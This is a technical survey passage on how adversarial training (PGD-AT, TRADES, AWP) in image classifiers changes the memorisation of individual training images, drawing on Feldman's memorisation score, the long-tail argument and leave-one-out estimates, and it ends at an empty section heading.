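# Memorisation of individual training points in adversarially robust models

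## What robust training and memorisation are

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "dog" to a photograph. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which are functions that turn the pixel values of an image into a probability for each label. They have up to many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss on a set of labelled examples. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Accuracy on a separate test set measures how well the network generalises to new images. Most experiments use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Some use MNIST (handwritten digits) or the much larger ImageNet.

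Neural networks that classify images make mistakes when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Robust training is the family of methods that reduces these mistakes. The networks also memorise some training images, which means they classify them correctly only because those images were in the training set. Robust training changes which images a network memorises and how strongly, and this affects accuracy on unusual inputs and the privacy of people whose data was used in training.

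### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled it "gibbon". They changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint the picture.

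The altered panda is an adversarial example. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example is any $x'$ that the network misclassifies and that satisfies

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and the norm defines how to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ℓ2 budget allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale of pixel values.

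Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. No pixel changes much, but the shift grows with the number of pixels. The fast gradient sign method uses the same idea in a one-step attack, moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This attack reduced one MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

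A report on a robust network therefore needs two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered examples that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attack searches within the budget for an alteration that causes an error.

### Adversarial training: PGD-AT and TRADES

Standard training lowers the loss on unaltered examples only. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example with the worst version of it inside the budget:

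$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big).$$

$f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for a large network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) is used to approximate it. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

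1. Start from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
4. Project back into the budget: if a pixel now differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$, reset the difference to $\epsilon$.
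5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the network's weights on the resulting image with the true label.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the update $x' \leftarrow \Pi\big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x'), y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. This form of adversarial training is called PGD-AT. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, so the attack could reach the edge of the allowed region and still change direction.

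PGD might miss a perturbation with a higher loss than the one it finds. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around single images, and the runs ended at very similar loss values. This is decent evidence that gradient methods would not find a much worse perturbation, though an isolated one could still exist. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for standard training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack, so robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

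TRADES, the other common method, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts: the examples that the network gets wrong anyway, and the examples that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

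$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big\{ L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_p \le \epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big) \Big\}.$$

The first term fits the label on the unaltered image. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and the altered image. This difference, $D$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. PGD again does the inner search, this time for the alteration that changes the output most. It starts from a slightly perturbed copy of the image, because at the image itself the difference is zero and the gradient gives no direction.

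The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose from 49.14% to 56.61%. The label appears only in the first term of the loss. This affects memorisation because a model trained with TRADES can fit an odd label at the image itself before it predicts that label in the surrounding region. PGD-AT has no such intermediate stage because it trains on the altered image and the label together.

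### Three meanings of memorisation

In the survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that memorisation has no widely adopted definition and that many papers use the word as a synonym for learning or fitting. Work on robust models mixes at least three meanings of the word.

Memorisation can mean capacity, the ability of a network and its training procedure to fit any labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 after giving every image a random label. It reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet, with about a million random labels from 1,000 classes, training accuracy still reached 95.20%. They also showed that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can represent every possible labelling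 of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. The same networks generalise well when trained on true labels, so a simple model class cannot be what keeps their test error low, a puzzle that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, repeated the random-label test with PGD-AT and TRADES.

Memorisation can also mean that a network classifies a particular training image correctly but would not have if that image had been left out of training. Memorisation in this sense is defined for a single example, given a dataset and a training procedure.

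The remaining meaning is storage, where someone can reconstruct training data from the model. For language models, a common definition counts a string as memorised if it occurs in only a few training examples and a prompt can make the model produce it. For image classifiers, the corresponding attack is model inversion, which searches for images that resemble the training data of a class.

Evidence for one of these kinds of memorisation is weak evidence for another, because a network can easily show one without the other. If a network can fit random labels but is trained on true ones, few of its correct answers may depend on any single training image. A network's prediction for a mislabelled photograph can depend strongly on having trained on that photograph, even if the network retains nothing about it beyond the wrong label. A reconstructed face may be an average over a class, and so depend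 on no individual photograph.

Experiments with random or flipped labels, and proofs about fitting every training point, concern capacity and its use. Leave-one-out measurements, and experiments that remove memorised points, concern dependence. Membership inference attacks, which guess whether an example was in the training set, look for observable signs of dependence, and reconstruction attacks test for storage. Some work does not fit neatly into any of these groups. For example, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) infers memorisation from training curves in which accuracy on hard training examples rises late while robust test accuracy falls. This pattern suggests dependence but does not measure it for any single image.

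### The memorisation score and influence

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave dependence its first formal definition. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and its $i$-th example $(x_i, y_i)$, the memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example. The probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights, since two runs on the same data give different networks. Suppose that 98 of 100 models trained with an image classify it correctly, and 35 of 100 models trained without it do. The score is 0.98 − 0.35 = 0.63. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised above some fixed value such as 0.5, so this one would count. The cut-off is a convention, and *Towards the Memorization Effect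 of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) sets it at 0.15, which makes 40% of CIFAR-100 "atypical".

A low score can arise in two ways. An easy image might be classified correctly by 99 of 100 models trained without it and by all 100 trained with it, which gives a score of 0.01. An image that training rarely fits might go from 3 correct models to 5, which gives 0.02. Standard networks fit nearly all their training images, so for them a low score usually marks an easy image. Robust networks can leave training images unfitted, so for them a low score alone does not show whether an image is easy or unfitted. For a robust model, "classifies correctly" can also refer to either the unaltered image or the image under attack, and the two resulting scores may differ.

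The influence of training example $i$ on another example, usually a test image $(x'_j, y'_j)$, is the chance that a model classifies that other example correctly when training includes $i$, minus the chance when training leaves $i$ out. An example's memorisation score is its influence on itself, as Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Computing exact values would take millions of training runs on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, so researchers estimate them from models trained on random subsets.

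Feldman also showed that the average memorisation score, in expectation over datasets, equals the expected generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. This is because an example left out of training is equivalent to a test example. A network with a large gap must therefore have memorised a good share of its training labels.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

Textbooks treat memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. Feldman argued that on many natural datasets a learner cannot generalise well without it.

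Images in a class such as birds show many species, poses and backgrounds, and each combination forms a subgroup. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In a training set of $n$ images, many rare subgroups will have exactly one member. If the learner cannot predict that image's label from the rest of the data, it can fit the image only by memorising the label.

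Whether memorising an example helps depends on how rare its subgroup is. If the subgroup's frequency is around $1/n$, test images will come from it at about that rate, so memorising the example lowers the test error by an amount of order $1/n$. If the subgroup is far rarer, or the example is a one-off anomaly, memorising it gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to determine which case applies, so a learner that does not memorise outliers will also miss useful rare examples. A long-tailed distribution contains many of these, and the resulting errors add up.

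Feldman's theorem puts a price on each miss. For any learning algorithm,

$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbf{E}\big[\text{number of unfitted examples seen once}\big],$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the unknown frequency of a subgroup, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup seen exactly once. Feldman calculated $\tau_1$ for a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has frequency proportional to $1/i$, with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 samples. Each unfitted example then adds at least about $0.47/n$ to the error. About 17% of the samples are the only ones from their subgroup, and an algorithm that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. For ten balanced classes,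 the best achievable error is around 15%.

The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. If a mislabelled example is unlike any other in the training set, nothing in the data shows that its label is wrong, so the best policy is to fit it. Memorising a wrong label can do harm when the image belongs to a large subgroup whose other images have the right label.

The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The learner must be unable to predict well on a subgroup before seeing a member of it, and its answer on that member must carry over to the others, a condition Feldman calls coupling. Both are plausible for neural networks, but the theorem does not prove them. Some support comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model and so blocks label memorisation. Feldman cites private models with 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7%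 on SVHN, a set of house-number images, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. Private training also adds noise, so the drop in accuracy may not all be due to the lack of memorisation.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more directly by searching for pairs in which a memorised training image raises accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set), and 1,298 of those test images depended strongly on a single training image. The two images in most pairs look alike. The overall effect is modest, though the thresholds for counting a pair were fairly strict. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help with new combinations of rare features.

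Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that this framework lumps valid rare examples together with noise, although the two affect fairness, robustness and privacy differently. The objection is fair as a guide to practice, but it does not refute the theorem, whose point is that the two cannot be told apart from a single sample. For robust models, a more pressing limit is that the theorem concerns clean error. Coupling between unaltered images of a subgroup does not guarantee coupling under attack, so the argument leaves open whether memorising a rare example improves robust accuracy on other images in its subgroup.

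### Two opposite expectations for robust training

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) argue in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that robust training should increase memorisation. The training objective requires the model to give the same answer throughout a ball around each example. Ideally this would hold for every possible input, but training can enforce it only around the training images. Each training image therefore shapes the model's behaviour across a whole region instead of at a single point, and so should have more influence on the trained model. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) draws the same conclusion.

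In an example from Song and colleagues, a robust CIFAR-10 network has 99% training and 87% test accuracy on unaltered images, and a standard one has 100% and 95%. If Feldman's identity holds at least roughly for these individual networks, the average memorisation score on unaltered images is about 0.12 for the robust network and 0.05 for the standard one.

The opposite prediction is that robust training makes odd examples too hard to fit. If a cat photograph is labelled "dog" and surrounded by correctly labelled cats, a standard network can make an exception at that one point. A robust network would have to output "dog" throughout a ball around the photograph, and that ball may overlap those of neighbouring cats, where the output has to be "cat". Mądry and colleagues note that even without such conflicts, separating balls takes a more complicated boundary than separating points. In their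 experiments, small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, report the same behaviour in larger networks. They found that the training images robust models get wrong include both mislabelled images and correctly labelled but atypical ones. In their account, adversarial training treats an atypical image of a dog like a cat labelled "dog", and memorises neither. They think this partly explains the drop in clean accuracy, which is consistent with Feldman's argument that a learner loses accuracy if it doesn't memorise rare examples.

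Lee and colleagues describe a mechanism that allows for both predictions. They analyse a two-class linear classifier in which hard examples lie close to the decision boundary and easy ones far from it. An example's contribution to the training gradient scales with $1 - \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is its distance from the boundary and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An attack with budget $\epsilon$ shortens that distance by $\epsilon$. With a budget of 0.8, the factor rises from 0.27 to 0.45 for a hard example at distance 1, but only from 0.007 to 0.015 for an easy one at distance 5. The attack thus makes hard examples much harder and barely changes easy ones. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training fits the hard examples only late, which Lee and colleagues attribute to memorisation of the labels.

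The two predictions are therefore compatible. The difficulty of fitting an odd example determines whether the network fits it at all, and the requirement to give the same answer across the ball determines how much the network depends on the examples it does fit. The robust network in Song and colleagues' comparison could show both effects. Its wider generalisation gap suggests more memorisation on average, but at 99% training accuracy it still misclassifies about 500 of the 50,000 training images, which could include the mislabelled and atypical images that Sanyal and colleagues describe.

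## Leave-one-out measurements of standard and robust models

The most direct test of whether robust training increases memorisation is to compare memorisation scores under standard and adversarial training. However, the compute needed for retraining limits how many examples, methods and datasets researchers can cover.

### The cost of exact retraining

An exact score for one image requires models trained on the whole dataset minus that image. Each such model either classifies the image correctly or doesn't, so estimating a probability takes repeated runs. If the true probability is $p$, an estimate from $t$ runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/t}$, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt{t})$. In the worst case, reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes 25 training runs per image, or 1.25 million runs for 50,000 images.

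Each run needs several times more computation with adversarial training, because every step of the PGD attack requires its own forward and backward pass. Lee and colleagues report that 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 47 hours on one GPU. At that speed, one leave-one-out run for each of the 50,000 training images would take about 270 years of GPU time, and 25 runs per image about 6,700.

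### The subset estimator

Feldman and Zhang reduce the cost by using every trained model to help score every image.

1. Draw $t$ random subsets of the training set, each containing $m$ of the $n$ images.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each image, take the models whose subset contains it and find the share that classify it correctly.
4. Find the same share among the models whose subset does not contain it, and subtract.

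If $I_k$ is the $k$-th subset and $h_k$ is the model trained on it, the estimate for image $i$ is

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{mem}}_m(i) = \Pr_k\big[h_k(x_i)=y_i \mid i \in I_k\big] - \Pr_k\big[h_k(x_i)=y_i \mid i \notin I_k\big],$$

where $k$ is a random choice among the $t$ models. The other images in each subset are random, so their effects tend to cancel between the two groups. The same models also give the influence of every training image on every test image. For that, steps 3 and 4 check the prediction on the test image instead.

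A larger $m$ brings the subsets closer to the full training set, but fewer models are then trained without any given image. Feldman and Zhang chose $m = 0.7n$. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. For each CIFAR-100 image, about 2,800 models were therefore trained with it and about 1,200 without it. With a ResNet-50, a common image network, 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more.

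The number of models determines the sampling error. Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}, \qquad p = \min\!\left(\frac{m}{n},\, 1-\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

This gives a typical error of at most 0.035 for 4,000 models and 0.049 for 2,000. The bound is loose because a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, which halves both figures.

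Smaller experiments have much larger errors. The earlier example score of 0.63, from 98 of 100 models against 35 of 100, has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{100} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.05 .$$

The true score could plausibly lie between 0.53 and 0.73. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the models trained without the image, because their success rate is closer to one half.

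The size of the subsets causes a second error, which training more models does not remove. Memorisation scores tend to be somewhat too high because the estimator uses models trained on only 70% of the data, which can correctly predict fewer labels from the rest of their training set. Feldman and Zhang's networks reached 72.3% test accuracy with 70% of CIFAR-100 and about 76% with all of it.

This bias is largest for images with near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100. Suppose two almost identical, unusual photographs share a label, and a model classifies both correctly exactly when it has trained on at least one. Exact leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, because removing one leaves the other in place. With 70% subsets, about 30% of the models trained without one photograph also lack the other, so both score about 0.3. With half-size subsets, they would score about 0.5. It is debatable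 whether the exact score is better here, since the model does depend on the pair. Feldman and Zhang note that the half-size version is closely related to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each participant with its average contribution to random groups.

When Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with two separate sets of 2,000 models, the memorisation scores agreed closely. The scores also agreed fairly well across four network architectures, though they differed more when the architectures differed more in accuracy. Feldman and Zhang suggest that scores depend little on architecture as long as accuracy is similar. Adversarial training lowers CIFAR-100 test accuracy by around 20 percentage points, so their suggestion gives no reason to expect robust models to have the same scores as standard ones.

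Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25. The original network had already trained on every image and had learned features that placed odd images close to others of their class. Most of the memorisation was in these features, so measuring it required retraining the whole network.

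### The average score and the generalisation gap

Feldman's identity gives the average score without estimating any individual one. Suppose the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one distribution. The average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

The first sum is the expected training accuracy. In the second, each model has trained on $n-1$ examples, and the example that tests it is independent of all of them. That example is statistically the same as a new test example. Taking the expectation over datasets gives

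$$\mathbf{E}\big[\text{average score}\big] = \mathbf{E}\big[\text{training accuracy with } n \text{ examples}\big] - \mathbf{E}\big[\text{test accuracy with } n-1 \text{ examples}\big].$$

With tens of thousands of examples, the difference between $n$ and $n-1$ is negligible. We can also use the identity to roughly estimate the subset bias. If Feldman and Zhang's networks fit nearly all their training images, the average CIFAR-100 score is about 0.28 with 70% of the data and 0.24 with all of it.

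Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, provide the best data for comparing standard and robust training in this way. They pooled the 60,000 training and test images of CIFAR-100 and trained 128 ResNet-18 networks per training method, each on a random half. Every image was used to train 64 of the 128 networks and held out from the other 64. With this design, the identity follows almost entirely from arithmetic, without assuming independent draws. Averaged over all images, the "with" shares give the networks' mean training accuracy, and the "without" shares give their mean accuracy on the held-out half.

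They did the same for CIFAR-10 and included adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. The average scores in the table are calculated from the accuracies Li and colleagues report.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 training / test accuracy (%) | Average score | CIFAR-100 training / test accuracy (%) | Average score |
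|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 / 92.8 | 0.07 | 100.0 / 70.3 | 0.30 |
| PGD-AT | 99.2 / 82.2 | 0.17 | 99.5 / 51.3 | 0.48 |
| TRADES | 96.2 / 80.0 | 0.16 | 98.0 / 49.0 | 0.49 |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 93.2 / 82.6 | 0.11 | 85.3 / 54.4 | 0.31 |
| TRADES with AWP | 91.9 / 80.5 | 0.11 | 95.9 / 51.3 | 0.45 |

PGD-AT raises the average memorisation score on CIFAR-100 from about 0.30 to 0.48. The whole increase comes from the second term of the identity, accuracy on held-out images, which falls by 19 points while training accuracy hardly changes. The robust network can predict fewer labels from the other images, so it needs to train on more of the images themselves to classify them correctly.

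This result only weakly supports Song and colleagues' explanation that robust training increases each image's influence by fixing the output across a ball around it. That effect would raise the average score, but so would anything else that lowers test accuracy while the network still fits its training data. For example, a standard network trained on far fewer images, with 51% test accuracy, would have about the same average.

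The AWP results also show that a network can be robust without a higher average memorisation score. On CIFAR-100, PGD-AT with AWP has an average score of 0.31, about the same as standard training, and reaches 23.9% robust accuracy, compared with 16.9% for plain PGD-AT. However, the AWP network misclassifies almost 15% of its training images, and an image that a network gets wrong even after training on it cannot have a high score. These low scores offset higher scores on other images, which keeps the average close to that of standard training.

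### A memorisation score under attack

The scores so far concern unaltered images. For a robust network it is at least as natural to ask whether training on an image lets the network classify it correctly throughout the surrounding ball. No standard per-image definition of this seems to exist, but two published definitions combine easily to give one. Song and colleagues call an input "secure" if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Putting that condition into Feldman's formula gives an adversarial memorisation score:

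$$\mathrm{mem}_\epsilon(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}\big[h(x')=y_i \text{ for all } x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)\big] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x')=y_i \text{ for all } x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)\big].$$

$B_\epsilon(x_i)$ is the ball of inputs within $\epsilon$ of the image $x_i$. Sanyal and colleagues define adversarial error as the opposite condition, in which at least one input in the ball gets the wrong label.

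The identity also holds for adversarial scores, because its derivation works for any definition of a correct answer. The average adversarial score equals expected robust training accuracy minus expected robust test accuracy, where the test accuracy is again for models trained on one fewer example. Song and colleagues report the accuracies needed to calculate both the standard and robust gaps for many networks, including some trained on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and on the Yale Face images (photographs of 38 people under different lighting). Dividing a gap in percentage points by 100 gives the average score.

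| Dataset and training method | Clean gap (points) | Robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT, ε = 2/255 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT, ε = 4/255 | 8.8 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT, ε = 8/255 | 12.7 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 11.5 | 29.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD-AT | 9.1 | 28.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, verified training | 0.8 | 0.4 |
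| Yale Face, standard | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Yale Face, PGD-AT | 3.2 | 21.4 |

Each row describes a single network, but the identity applies to an average over many networks, so small differences between rows mean little, though large ones are still informative. Standard training on CIFAR-10 gives an average adversarial score of zero, because the attack succeeds on every training and test image. PGD-AT with the usual budget gives about 0.49, nearly four times the same network's clean average of 0.13.

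No image can score more than 1, so an average adversarial score of 0.49 means that at least about half the training images have a positive score. The clean average could come from as few as 13% of the images. Feldman's long-tail argument connects memorisation with rare and mislabelled examples, but under attack the network must also depend on many training images that are neither rare nor mislabelled.

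The comparison with TRADES suggests that much of this dependence does not help on new images. The PGD-AT and TRADES networks have almost the same robust test accuracy (46.6% and 46.5%), but PGD-AT classifies 96% of its training images correctly under attack and TRADES only 76%. The 20 extra points of robust training accuracy contribute to the adversarial score but do not improve robust test accuracy.

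Robust training can lower the clean average and barely raise the adversarial one if the network does not fit its data, as the verified-training row shows. In verified training, the loss uses a provable upper limit on the harm that any perturbation within the budget could do. This objective is so hard to meet that the Fashion-MNIST network classified only 75% of its unaltered training images correctly, compared with 100% for standard training. Its clean average score is about 0.01, while the standard network's is 0.08.

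These robust gaps depend on the PGD attack. A stronger attack might find errors that PGD misses, so PGD accuracy can overstate the share of secure images in both the training and the test set, and the measured gap could be too large or too small. Verified accuracy can understate that share, because it counts only images that the method can prove secure. For the verified Fashion-MNIST network, PGD accuracy shows that at most 65.8% of training images are secure, and verified accuracy shows that at least 61.5% of test images are. Its true robust gap is therefore at most about 4 percentage points.

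### Measurements on individual points

Scores for individual images show which ones account for the increase in the average. Li and colleagues computed these scores by applying Feldman and Zhang's method to 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images. An image's score was generally higher under PGD-AT than under standard training. They conclude that adversarially trained models memorise many images that standard models do not.

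They made the same comparison for two changes to standard training. Random changes of brightness and colour left the scores about the same. DisturbLabel, which replaces some labels with wrong ones during training, lowered many scores, especially high ones. The accuracy gaps are consistent with both results, averaging 0.30 for the colour changes and 0.28 for DisturbLabel. These results make it less likely that the upward shift under PGD-AT is an artefact of the estimator.

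If Li and colleagues used their 128 networks per method for these scores, as seems likely, the standard deviation is up to about 0.09 for each score and up to about 0.13 for the difference between an image's two scores. A small change for a single image could easily be noise, but sampling noise cannot explain an average rise of 0.18. Training on half-size subsets also inflates the scores under both methods. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* reports that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images reached 57% clean test accuracy and over 99% training accuracy. This implies an average score of about 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the half-size sets.

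The increase varies between images. Li and colleagues compared the distributions of confidence for networks trained with and without each of three photographs, which showed a raccoon, a train and a camel. They measured confidence as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. Standard networks hardly memorised the raccoon. Adversarial training separated its two distributions, and a larger budget separated them further. For the train, which had a middling score, the distributions were already well separated at a budget of 1/255. Standard networks had already memorised the camel, and adversarial training made little difference.

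Li and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck for images already at high risk. The score itself must have a ceiling, since an image at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1. Logarithmic confidence has no upper limit, so the ceiling there is a real finding, though three images are weak evidence for it. The ceiling implies that the extra memorisation occurs mostly in images with low or middling scores under standard training. Some high scores can also fall, because a robust network may fail to fit an odd image, but this must have been rare in these PGD-AT networks, which fit 99.5% of their unaltered training images.

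Song and colleagues had earlier run a small retraining experiment on CIFAR-10. They removed ten training images, one from each class, retrained the network, and recorded how much its confidence in each removed image changed. After six retrainings, they had this measure of sensitivity for 60 images. They did this for a standard network and a robust one trained with PGD-AT, and the robust network was more sensitive.

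The design avoids the subset bias because each retrained network saw 49,990 of the 50,000 images. Removing ten images from different classes probably has much the same effect as removing one. The main weakness is that each value compares one original network with one retrained network. Two runs on identical data would also differ in confidence, perhaps by more for robust networks, so part of the measured sensitivity may be random variation. The sample is also small. With average scores of 0.05 and 0.13, 60 random images would contain the equivalent of about three fully memorised images for the standard network and eight for the robust one. The experiment supports the same conclusion as Li and colleagues' comparison but adds little precision.

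In the newest retraining experiment, Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training and took the 5,000 hardest. They trained one PGD-AT network on all 50,000 images and another on the remaining 45,000. The first reached up to 100% accuracy on the hard images, and the second reached 0%. When they repeated the experiment with the 5,000 easiest images, the network that had not trained on them still classified a large share correctly.

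The difference of nearly 100 points is not an average of leave-one-out scores, because removing 5,000 hard images at once also removes similar hard images that might have helped the network classify each other, as in the example of the two near-duplicates. The selection method also contributes to the difference, since images that networks get wrong for most of training are likely to be ones they would get wrong without training on them. The experiment shows that the robust network fits these images only by training on them or on others in the group. These images are a tenth of the dataset, so they can add at most 0.1 to the average score. If the robust gap in this experiment was similar to the 49.5 points in Song and colleagues' network, many easier images must also have had substantial adversarial scores.

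### Scores borrowed from standard models

Feldman and Zhang published their CIFAR-100 and ImageNet scores, and several studies of robust training use these instead of computing their own. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* uses them to select atypical images (scores above 0.15) and typical images (below 0.02), then examines networks trained with PGD. In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) use the scores to design a method to reduce memorisation in PGD-AT and TRADES networks. They point out that strict leave-one-out would take $n+1$ training runs for $n$ images, even with only one run per training set.

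A score borrowed from standard networks measures how strongly those networks depend on an image. It can be used to study how robust training treats the images that standard training memorises, but it does not measure how much a robust network memorises. Standard and robust scores can differ greatly in either direction. An image with a wrong label may score close to 1 under standard training and close to 0 under adversarial training, if the robust network never fits it. In Li and colleagues' comparison, many other images have low standard scores and much higher robust ones.

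The accuracies in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* allow a rough check on the typical group. The paper counts a test image as typical if standard networks classify it correctly at least 80% of the time and its classification does not depend strongly on any atypical training image. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 classified about 85% of these test images correctly when unaltered and 44% under attack. On the whole training set, its accuracy under attack was 85%. If the network fits typical training images at least as often as the rest, and if without training on them it would do no better on them than on typical test images, their average adversarial score is around 0.4 or higher (0.85 minus 0.44). The borrowed scores for the same training images are below 0.02.

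This distinction reconciles two findings that appear to conflict. The 2025 survey of memorisation and the long tail by Li and colleagues reports that adversarial training fails to fit images with high self-influence, but also that adversarially trained models memorise more images than standard ones. An image that robust networks misclassify even after training on it cannot have high self-influence under robust training. The first finding must therefore refer to self-influence in standard networks, while the second concerns memorisation in robust ones.

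Luo and Li use an image's loss as a proxy for its memorisation score because the loss correlates with Feldman and Zhang's scores. On a CIFAR-100 baseline, the rank correlation was 0.50 for images the network had trained on and 0.78 for held-out images. The baseline was apparently a standard network, since its accuracy was 70.1%, far above the 50.9% of their PGD-AT networks. The correlation with scores recomputed for robust networks could be higher or lower.

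Another proxy is the share of networks that classify an image correctly without having trained on it. Feldman and Zhang observe that one minus this share usually equals the memorisation score, because standard networks fit almost everything they train on. This estimate can be badly wrong for robust networks. If they never classify an image correctly, whether or not they trained on it, the estimate is 1 but the true score is 0.

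### Evidence beyond small images

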